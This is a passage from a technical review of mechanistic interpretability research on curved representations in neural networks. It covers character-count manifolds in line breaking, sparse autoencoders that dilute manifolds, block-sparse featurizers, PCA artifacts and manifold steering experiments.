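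The reason is that a similarity that depends only on the distance between two counts is a sum of waves, and a space with few dimensions has room for only a few of them. Each wave needs a circle, which takes up two dimensions. Suppose six dimensions hold three circles, and that the counts go around them once, twice and three times. If two counts are x degrees apart on the slowest circle, and the circles have equal weight, their similarity is

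(cos x + cos 2x + cos 3x) / 3

| Angle x between two counts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.46 |
| 75° | −0.44 |
| 125° | 0.02 |
| 180° | −0.33 |

The similarity falls below zero, recovers and falls again. Adding waves would cancel out these swings but require more dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing.

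In terms of features, ringing is interference, the unwanted overlap between directions that share a small subspace. The ripples and the interference are the same dot products. This is the most convincing part of the case that the two descriptions are equivalent, because it is arithmetic.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer another explanation of ripples, motivated in part by the line-breaking study. It is based on patterns in the text a model learns from. For example, how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues proved that simple word-embedding models trained on such text arrange the words along waves, and the faster waves produce the ripples. The two explanations use similar mathematics and could both be true, since one concerns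 what works well in a small space and the other concerns what the data contain. But the proof is about words that appear in text, and no word means "42 characters into the line", so it's unclear whether it covers character counts.

### Tests of the mechanism

A curve in a plot might have no effect on what the model does, so Gurnee and colleagues erased the six-dimensional count subspace from an early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline but hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, the researchers also erased random subspaces of the same size.

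They also changed the count directly. In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether Haiku predicted a newline, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the count subspace. The same kind of substitution worked for characters remaining, in a two-dimensional subspace.

These experiments show that Haiku uses the information in these subspaces. They don't favour one description over the other, because erasing the subspace removes both the curve and most of what the ten features contribute. Replacing one average with another also both moves along the curve and changes which features are active.

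The researchers then used their understanding of the mechanism to design what they call visual illusions. Some heads that help with counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In files that list changes to source code, the same heads also attend to the marker "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and Haiku stopped predicting a newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested lowered the newline's probability only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the heads tended to lower it more. This is good evidence for the role of the heads, but it doesn't favor either account, because the prediction came from studying where the heads attend, which both accounts include.

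### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues describe features and manifolds as "dual lenses on the same underlying object". A position on the curve describes the character count completely, and so do the strengths of the ten features, apart from a small reconstruction error. Likewise, one can describe a boundary head by the rotation it performs or by a table of connections between count features and width features. The researchers claim only that this equivalence holds "sometimes", although they expect that discrete features can generally approximate the geometric structures models learn, at least locally.

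Dividing a curve into features normally requires a further assumption, but here the division seems less arbitrary. Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar tuning curves, and the larger ones did not cut the curve into ever finer pieces. The researchers therefore called the division "in some sense canonical", and they suggest that the start of the line anchors it. However, they compared only crosscoders, and a sparse autoencoder with different built-in assumptions might divide the curve differently.

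The features also contain information that the curve leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that respond about 20 to 45 characters into a line. One is active on lines of every width, another mostly on wide lines, and the third mostly near the end of a line. The curve hides these differences because it averages activations at each character count. Researchers could show them by plotting a surface over both count and line width, but they would first have to know that width mattered.

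The geometric description is simpler. If the line widths and the counts had ten features each, a boundary head would need a table of 100 connections, but "rotate this curve by a small offset" covers all of them. Gurnee and colleagues say that stopping at the features incurs a "complexity tax", because the resulting account may be true but breaks the mechanism into needlessly many pieces. The simpler account also helped them predict the extra boundary heads, though if the descriptions are equivalent, someone with enough patience could have made the same prediction from the table. The added complexity makes the model harder to understand, but it isn't evidence that the features are wrong.

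Features helped in a different way, by showing the researchers what to look for. The team first tried to understand line breaking without them, using probes and swapping activations between prompts, and made little progress. They were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and didn't expect the model to store the line width only at newlines. But dozens of the features seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and their roles became clear only when the researchers measured their activity on text with known line widths.

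Geometry is also harder to apply when nobody knows which quantity to plot. Character count is easy to name and measure, so the researchers could average the activations at each count. They expect the approach to be much harder for concepts without an obvious numerical scale, and they used only features to describe the parts of the circuit that deal with meaning. They called for methods that find curved structures automatically. Goodfire has since proposed one, the block-sparse featurizer, which splits activations into subspaces instead of single directions, and has applied it to vision models.

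### Line breaking in open models

Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the study on the same model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tried to reproduce it in models with public weights, using 1,000 documents with 150-character lines. Where a line should end, the GPT-2 models predicted a newline only 12% to 20% of the time. Pythia-410m did so 64% of the time, although it is smaller than the largest GPT-2 model, and Gemma-2-9B did so 78% of the time. T-Tech suspects that differences in training data explain the gap.

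The models that could do the task had curves similar to Haiku's, but in the stronger models three directions held at least 94% of the variance between average activations, compared with six directions for 95% in Haiku. The count was also easiest to read somewhat later in the network than in Haiku, most often in layers 3 to 6. Existing SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B contained features with hill-shaped tuning curves, and the directions of the selected features reproduced most of the curve. This supports the claim that features and curve describe the same thing in other models too, but T-Tech didn't test whether the models used either.

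Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring how many characters too early the model broke its lines. For lines 150 characters wide, removing the three directions in which the average activations varied most raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. As in Haiku, the subspace that contains the curve matters for line breaking.

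The shape of the curve is less certain. Todd and colleagues also defined an ideal helix, with two directions for its rotation and one for its steady rise. Removing those three directions did little harm at widths up to 150. The ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the helix directions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300, because the real curve didn't make a second turn. T-Tech had found that the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the line width of 150 it had chosen. The single turn may therefore partly reflect the range of counts that researchers sampled, and "helix" is probably too specific a name for what these models have.

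Todd and colleagues then trained Llama to bring its activations closer to the ideal helix, without training it on where lines should end. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But training the model to arrange the counts along a straight line lowered the error to 8.4, so much of the benefit seems to come from a clearer count and only a little from the helix. The helix also didn't account for the whole improvement, since copying the trained model's helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9.

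### Beyond character counts

The same kind of mechanism appears in other counting tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence with a given number of words. The researchers found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the end approaches, with each head most active over a different part of the sentence. These heads also work when the model has to infer the length. If a prompt contains several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at the end of each string. When the researchers replaced the activations there with ones from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would be shorter.

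Inside these heads, the target length and the current position lie on two aligned curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues searched a large collection of text for other places where the heads' output signals that an end is near. They found examples in tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and the cells of text tables. They picked the most interesting examples by hand, so the search shows that the mechanism has many uses but doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on it. The result is also not fully independent, because Gurnee and Ameisen led the Haiku study.

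All these tasks involve a known quantity that rises or falls in order. *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* adds another such quantity, the model's progress through a chain of reasoning, which traces one turn of a helix in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models. When the researchers replaced the natural curve with an artificial helix that turned at constant speed, the model's reasoning collapsed. They take this as a sign that the same subspace also carries information about numbers, which the helix does not describe.

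Karkada and colleagues' theory of curved arrangements covers places on a map, which have two coordinates, as well as single quantities. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend this kind of theory to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models place objects in the night sky on a sphere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that SAE features tile other manifolds too, with each feature covering a small part.

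These examples make it likely that both descriptions will work for many concepts with a natural order or set of coordinates. They are weaker evidence about concepts with neither. Even the line-breaking circuit contains a "say aluminum" feature, and Gurnee and colleagues don't offer a curve or surface to replace it.

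## Do sparse features keep curved structures whole or break them up?

Gurnee and colleagues could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten character-count features belonged together because they could test the features on text with known line widths. Usually, researchers have a list of tens of thousands of features and don't know which describe the same curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied what happens to manifolds in such lists, first with artificial shapes and then in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

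### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength. Bhalla and colleagues replace the directions with manifolds. An activation a is then a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

a ≈ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Each activation is a sum of points from only a few of the network's many manifolds. For the sentence "It was 95 degrees on Tuesday", one point might lie on a curve for temperature and another on the ring of weekdays. If a manifold is a straight line from the origin, a point on it is a direction multiplied by a strength, so ordinary features are a special case of manifolds.

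This model of activations is partly discrete, because each manifold either contributes to an activation or doesn't. Only the position on a contributing manifold is continuous. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to define precisely what it would mean for an SAE to find a manifold, and they don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly. They also admit that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly out of hope.

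### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct every point on it. The group can have at most as many features as the manifold's subspace has dimensions, so at most two for a circle and three for a sphere. Moving along the manifold changes only the strengths of these features, which work like coordinates.

An SAE can also tile the manifold, using different features for different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, each feature covers a patch that barely overlaps with the others. In dilution, several features are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of features is then much larger than the number of dimensions, often about ten times as large.

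| | Features active at one point | Features for the whole manifold | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | All of the group | At most one per dimension | Active together |
| Shattering | One or very few | Many | Rarely active together |
| Dilution | Several | Many | Some active together, others not |

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture must occur under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, k of the SAE's directions span that subspace, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold accurately. Capture follows if the overlap between any two directions in the SAE's whole list is below

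1 / (2k − 1)

where overlap means the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For a three-dimensional subspace the limit is 1/5, or 78.5 degrees. If the directions are this different from each other, no other combination of features can stand in for the right k features, and the contribution of any others is at most about as large as the reconstruction error.

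This condition is demanding. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an overlap of at least 1/2, so an SAE that meets the condition can have at most two directions in the circle's plane. Seven weekday features spaced 51 degrees apart fail it, because neighbouring features have an overlap of 0.62. For a circle, the theorem's condition therefore nearly rules out the extra features that make tiling possible. The theorem also applies to an idealised procedure that picks features one at a time, not to the single-step encoder of a trained SAE.

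Feature strengths in a standard SAE also can't be negative, so two perpendicular features can reach only the quarter of the plane between them. A circle around the origin would normally need at least three features.

SpaDE, the type of SAE that represents concepts as prototypes instead of directions, has a different problem. The strengths it assigns to prototypes must add up to 1, so it averages them instead of adding their separate contributions. Each prototype must therefore represent a combination, such as "hot and Tuesday". Seven weekdays and ten temperatures would need up to 70 prototypes, compared with 17 separate features. SpaDE did well in tests where each point belonged to one cluster, but Bhalla and colleagues prove that its prototypes can't isolate one manifold when several contribute at once.

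### The test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues began with eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and straight segments. They made six variants of each, rescaled all 48 to the same overall size, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations, varying the number of features active at a time from 3 to 25.

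They scored capture by selecting about as many features as a shape's subspace has dimensions and measuring how much of the shape's variation those features could reconstruct. The score was highest when about four features were active at a time. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share features and broke up. Having many more led to dilution, in which several redundant features were active at each point.

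Even at the best setting, with four active features, the SAE can't have captured all four shapes completely. The 48 shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so a sum of four shapes needs about 10.5.

### The test on Llama

For Llama, the researchers wrote or collected sets of sentences that varied mainly in one respect. One set used the sentence "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 different temperatures. Other sets varied concepts such as age, colour, the day of the week and the year in history. Plots of the activations at layer 19 showed smooth curves and surfaces.

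They also trained five types of SAE on the same layer: standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, and two TopK variants, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The SAEs had between 32,768 and 65,536 features, and the analysis used only those that explained at least about 85% of the variance in Llama's activations. For each manifold, the researchers added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. If an SAE had captured the manifold, the reconstruction should have stopped improving once the number of features matched the number of dimensions.

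Instead, it kept improving well beyond that point. Individual features had hill-shaped tuning curves that covered overlapping stretches of a manifold, so the SAEs had not split the manifolds into separate patches either. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds, spreading each one across overlapping features.

This conclusion seems broadly right, though the number of extra features is uncertain. The researchers knew exactly what each shape contributed to an activation in the artificial data but not in Llama, so some of the extra features in Llama may describe other differences between the sentences.

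### The rhyme manifold

Goodfire gives an example of how confusing the pieces can look. Its researchers found a region of a language model's activation space that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire".

Goodfire lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct this manifold, with automatically generated labels. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, human evolutionary history, boundaries between HTML tags, and the sides of triangles. None of them mentions rhyme or sound.

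The labels are a little more helpful than this selection suggests. Seventeen of the 23 describe words that contain the letters "or", so someone who saw them side by side might guess that they involved spelling or sound. But the features are scattered between numbers 2,478 and 31,747 in the SAE's list, and the other six labels would still be puzzling. Part of the confusion may also come from incomplete labels, since a feature can respond to something its label leaves out.

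### Regrouping the features

Researchers can try to reassemble a structure that has been split across features by checking which features are active at the same time. Simple counts of how often features coincide are misleading, because a feature that is almost always active will coincide with every other feature, and two features can coincide only because both tend to accompany a third.

Bhalla and colleagues deal with this by using the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons. For each input, let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive features is proportional to

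exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum covers every pair of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The number Jᵢⱼ, called the coupling, measures the direct tie between features i and j once the model has accounted for all the others. If two features have a coupling of 1 and nothing else affects them, both are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be active together as the first is to be active alone. A coupling of −1 reverses this ratio, and a coupling of 0 means that the features have no direct tie.

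Couplings should be positive between features that capture a manifold and negative between features that shatter it, so the method groups features with strong couplings of either sign. Negative couplings matter because a Monday feature and a Thursday feature may never be active together, even though both represent days of the week. Dilution produces a mixture of signs, which makes the groups harder to find.

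An older approach groups features whose directions are similar, as Engels and colleagues did when they found the circle of weekdays. This can fail because features on the same manifold need not point in similar directions. Two perpendicular features that capture a circle have a cosine similarity of zero, as do many unrelated features. In the ring of seven weekdays, Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.90.

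Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how closely features are related, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three sets clearly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, but similarity of direction did not. The test used only nine features, however, and comparing directions did work for Engels and colleagues on weekdays, probably because each day's direction is fairly close to the next one's, which links the whole ring.

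The researchers then applied the Ising method to an SAE with 32,768 features, without specifying which concepts to look for. It found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a manifold they had not known about, which tracks how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text describes. These examples show that the method can find manifolds, but they don't show how many of its groups are spurious. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of regrouping "a workaround, not a solution".

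### Returns from larger SAEs

A larger SAE may not help, because it could use its extra features on manifolds it has already found, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) explain in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Each additional feature tends to go wherever it most reduces the SAE's loss, the total penalty that training minimises. If every concept is a single direction, one feature per concept is enough, and an SAE with N features finds the N most common concepts. But a manifold can take up far more features. When the researchers trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of features. If the circle is common enough, dividing it more finely can reduce the loss more than finding a rare concept would.

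To see how much this could matter, suppose that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many features finds only five times as many concepts. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common concept was a manifold and the rest were single directions. There, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

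Real SAEs may avoid this problem. All the points on the circle were equally far from the origin, as if the concept always had the same strength. Michaud and colleagues also let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, which they consider more realistic. Adding features then stopped improving the SAEs after about two per dimension. For a circle, that means four features, one for each direction along each of two axes.

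Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of fine tiling in existing SAEs. Many features tiling one short curve would have almost identical directions, but this was rare in the public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model. It was more common in an SAE for the image model InceptionV1, though some of those features may be duplicates. They leave the question open. The dilution in Llama suggests that SAEs often use more features than a manifold needs, but the excess is far smaller than 97 million features.

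Manifolds may also limit how accurate an SAE can become. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For a fixed number of active features, researchers often describe an SAE's reconstruction error by

error ≈ A·n^−r + B

where n is the number of features in the list, r is the rate of improvement, and B is the error that remains however large the list becomes. OpenAI researchers had earlier measured a rate of 0.181 at one layer of GPT-4. At that rate, ten times as many features reduce the first term by about a third.

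Zaher and colleagues found that the apparent rate varied between layers, and that the curvature of the activations predicted it better than any other single measure. Curvature and the number of dimensions together also predicted the rate in layers left out of the fit, and did so better than layer depth.

Curvature and dimension tend to vary together in real layers, so the researchers trained more SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds, varying the two independently. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variance in the rate of improvement, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variance in the error that remained in the largest SAEs, and dimension explained 23%. This remaining error was close to zero for flat manifolds.

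Curvature matters because the weighted sums of a given few directions fill only a flat subspace. A circle need not be a problem, since it lies in a plane. But when a manifold bends through more dimensions than the SAE has active features, each set of active features fits only a nearly flat patch. The error grows with the square of the patch's size. For example, a curve that bends like a circle of radius 1 is 0.015 away from its tangent after 10 degrees and 0.060 away after 20.

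More features allow smaller patches, so the error may not have a true lower limit. Zaher and colleagues claim only that the remaining error falls slowly over the sizes they could study. In the Gemma models, they could estimate the limit B for only six layers.

### A defence of discrete features

Tiling a manifold does not destroy its geometry, because the directions and strengths of the features in an accurate SAE still preserve the distances between points. Bhalla and colleagues agree, and report that different SAEs give similar coordinates for the same manifold even when their individual features differ. Their SAEs left up to 15% of the variance unexplained, so some geometry may be missing, but their main criticism is that the SAEs organise the rest badly.

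A feature's label can also be accurate for the part of the manifold that the feature covers. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* acknowledges this, and describes a feature for cold weather at one end of the temperature manifold and one for extreme heat at the other. The cold-weather feature may be more convenient than the whole curve for checking whether a model is processing a text about cold weather.

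Dividing a manifold into features may sometimes be more accurate than keeping it whole. Bhalla and colleagues treat the days of the week as a manifold, and their plots show SAE features that each respond mainly to one day. But Gupta and colleagues found seven separate weekday states with gaps between them. If they are right, one feature per day describes the weekdays better than a continuous ring does.

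Years are another example. Most of the SAEs had features for the decade and features for a year's last digit, which are active once every ten years. A feature active in 1907, 1917 and 1927 picks out a regularity rather than a fragment of a smooth curve through history, and someone who saw only the curve might miss that regularity.

This defence is less convincing for the rhyme manifold, where the main thing to explain is the order of the words, and no single label describes that order.

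### Block-sparse featurizers

Instead of regrouping features after training, researchers can build the groups into the method. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, did this with the block-sparse featurizer. Each unit in its list is a block, a small set of directions that spans a subspace of, say, three dimensions. In its simplest form, it processes an activation in four steps:

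- It calculates the activation's coordinates in every block.
- It measures each block's strength as the length of its list of coordinates, so the coordinates (3, 4) give a strength of 5.
- It keeps the few strongest blocks and sets the others to zero.
- It adds up the contributions of the blocks it has kept.

The choice of blocks is discrete, as in an SAE, but the position within each chosen block is continuous. Rotating a block's axes changes its coordinates but not its strength, so the selection doesn't depend on which axes training produced. The coordinates can also be negative because there is no ReLU, and Goodfire reports that removing it mattered in every version its researchers built. With a ReLU, a three-dimensional block with perpendicular directions could reach only an eighth of its subspace.

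Fel and colleagues first tested three versions of the method on artificial sums of manifolds. For each manifold, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the manifold's variation that block reconstructed. The average was between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. This was a favourable test because the data had exactly the structure the method assumes.

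For the image model DINOv3, whose true manifolds are unknown, they compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. Choosing 10 blocks from 1,000 takes 78 bits, while choosing 30 single features from 3,000 takes 239. Both descriptions must also include 30 strengths or coordinates.

Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every list size and sparsity level the researchers tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. Even when blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used about three. Description length in bits is a reasonable measure of the "complexity tax" that Gurnee and colleagues described, though a shorter description isn't necessarily closer to how the network works.

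Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so does each SAE feature. But a single block stayed active at every orientation and represented the orientation by its position. As a curve in the image turned through a full circle, the position traced one loop in one plane, two in a second and three in a third. These three patterns accounted for 89% of the block's variance. In the second plane, curves 180 degrees apart have the same position, which may explain why some neurons respond to both.

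Fel and colleagues conclude that the SAE, not the network, splits curves into many features. That goes too far for this example, because the curve-detecting neurons are part of the network and also divide up the orientations.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), at Columbia University, ran an independent test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* using artificial data with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. They measured recovery both when concepts occurred independently and when some tended to occur together.

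| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features regrouped by overall patterns of activity | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE features regrouped by direct ties | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping helped, but less when concepts were correlated, because features from different manifolds could then seem to belong together. The block-sparse featurizer didn't have this problem, though its score was well below what Fel and colleagues had reported. It still split some manifolds, nearly always between two blocks, and changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete for each input, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

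They had less success with the size of the blocks. When every block has three dimensions, up to three unrelated straight features can end up in one block, so the method can wrongly merge concepts as well as split them. They tried to solve this by mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training failed to match features with blocks of the right size in every version. They found that most features in the image models DINOv3 and CLIP were spread over several blocks.

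Other researchers have begun to extend the method. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses information about the objects in images to give each block a more specific meaning. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the method to models that control robots, and reports blocks for what the robot sees, for language, and for progress through a task.

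Blocks are less clearly suited to language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks applied directly to language or video would be mismatched to the data, just as SAEs are mismatched to manifolds. They expect hierarchical or time-dependent structure to need a different kind of unit. The best evidence for blocks comes from image models, even though the best evidence of the problem they are meant to fix, that SAEs dilute manifolds, comes from a language model.

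## Does a network use its curved geometry, or does it only show in plots?

Researchers usually find a curve in a network by averaging the activations for each value of a quantity, such as each day or each character count, and plotting the averages along the directions in which they vary most. Statisticians have long known that such procedures can turn ordinary data into arcs and loops. To learn whether a network uses a curve, researchers have to move the activations along it and see what happens to the output.

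### Horseshoes in ordinary data

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, measured how often each pair of 401 representatives disagreed across 669 votes in the United States House of Representatives in 2005. They then mapped the representatives with multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match a given table as closely as possible. Each party formed a horseshoe, although the simplest account of the votes is that members of a party differ along a straight line from left to right.

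Diaconis and colleagues proved that such a line produces a horseshoe when the table compresses large distances. In their model, the representatives sit at equal intervals from 0 to 1, and the table contains 1 − e^(−d) in place of each true distance d. A representative in the middle is then 0.39 from each end. On a straight line the two ends would be 0.79 apart, but the table puts them only 0.63 apart, so the three points have to form a triangle. With many representatives, the two coordinates of the one at position x are roughly proportional to

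sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

with angles in radians. From one end of the line to the other, the sine climbs from about −1 to 1, while the cosine rises from −1 to 1 and falls back again. Together they trace the horseshoe.

PCA produces similar shapes from data with even less structure. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) examines a point that takes 1,000 random steps in a space of 10,000 dimensions. After t of n steps, its position along the k-th component is approximately a constant times cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola. Every step was random, so the parabola reflects little more than each position being close to the one before it.

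Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn in which PCA found oscillations in smooth signals that were merely shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a small example of how shifts can mislead. Suppose every neuron produces the same bell-shaped response z(t), multiplied by its own constant aᵢ, but researchers record the neurons in different sessions and each response comes slightly early or late by τᵢ. Neuron i's response is then approximately

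aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bell. A population that carries one signal now seems to carry two. Dyer and Kording warn that any result of this kind is "compatible with a large family of potential realities".

PCA only rotates and flattens the data, so a curve in a PCA plot reflects how the activations are arranged, but it doesn't show whether the curve has a function in the network. An arc can appear whenever activations change smoothly with a quantity and distant values are all about equally different. Detectors that respond to overlapping ranges of numbers would produce this pattern, because the activations for 10 would share no active detectors with those for either 60 or 90.

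At least one language model, GPT-2, likely has curved geometry that it doesn't use. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Hanna and others, who found that the numbers from 0 to 100 are arranged in a U-shape in GPT-2 but that this arrangement has no causal role.

### A test for features with more than one dimension

The weekdays form a closed circle, but two ordinary features that happen to share a plane could also produce a circle in a plot. To test whether a feature is genuinely multi-dimensional, Engels and colleagues used two measurements, one for each way it could split into simpler parts.

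The test for independence estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. It repeats the estimate for many rotations of the plane and keeps the lowest value. This value is zero for a round cloud of normally distributed points but positive for points on a unit circle, where a first coordinate of 1 means the second must be 0 in every rotation.

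One test for parts that are never active together measures the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. If the seven days had perpendicular directions, six of them would have a value of exactly zero along Monday's direction, so the share would be 86%. On a circle, a straight line passes through at most two of the seven days, so the share is at most 29%.

Engels and colleagues applied both tests to 1,000 clusters of SAE directions from GPT-2. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, although months fell to 105th when they combined the scores differently. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable clusters. Such features may be rare, or the method may miss them.

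### Changing the day on the circle

These scores don't show whether later layers use the plane, so Engels and colleagues also intervened on it. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 although it has circles for both days and months, so a model can evidently have the circle without being able to do the task.

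To change the day in Mistral and Llama, the researchers took the five directions in which the activations for the day varied most and fitted a map from these to a circle. They then replaced the activation's position on the circle with one for another day, such as Thursday, calculated from that day's angle alone rather than copied from a real activation. They set the rest of the activation to its average so that no other trace of the original day could affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the angle determined which day the model used.

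Intervening on the plane the researchers found by clustering SAE directions also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 on the model's internal scale of scores, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to that layer's activations. But the SAE plane, found with a tool built on discrete features, was more robust. When the researchers used the same two planes in layer 6, the SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32 and the fitted plane gave none.

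These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle. They don't show that the models add two days by rotating around it, because the researchers changed the day before the addition and looked only at the final answer.

### Steering along a curve

If a curve matters to a network, the path between two points on it should matter as well as the endpoints. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in several models in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). The easiest to picture is a small network that predicts video of Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build momentum to escape a valley.

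Part of this network turns each video frame into 64 numbers. As the car's position changes, these activations follow a curve that bends back on itself, because the network gives similar activations to the wall at one end and the goal at the other. Suppose we want to move the car from position −0.4 to position 0.4, near the goal. The usual method, linear steering, takes the activations h₀ and h₁ for the two positions and moves between them in a straight line:

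h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

Manifold steering instead increases the position gradually from −0.4 to 0.4 and uses the point on the fitted curve for each position. With linear steering, the network produced frames in which the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous before the car jumped to its destination. With manifold steering, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances in the network's behaviour, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. These figures are weaker evidence than the frames the network predicted, because the researchers calculated "behaviour" from how close an activation was to the average activation for each position, not from those frames.

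They tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four letters after m?" They averaged the activations for each answer in layer 28 of 32, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions with PCA, and fitted a smooth curve through them. They fitted a second curve to the square roots of the probabilities the model gave to each answer, because ordinary distance between square roots is a sensible measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For weekdays this second curve is also a loop, since the model puts most of its probability on one day and most of the rest on that day's neighbours.

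Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters and ages. With straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

They then steered between each pair of answers in 50 steps. On a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. On straight paths like this, probability jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than every possible answer. On paths along the curve, probability moved through the answers in order.

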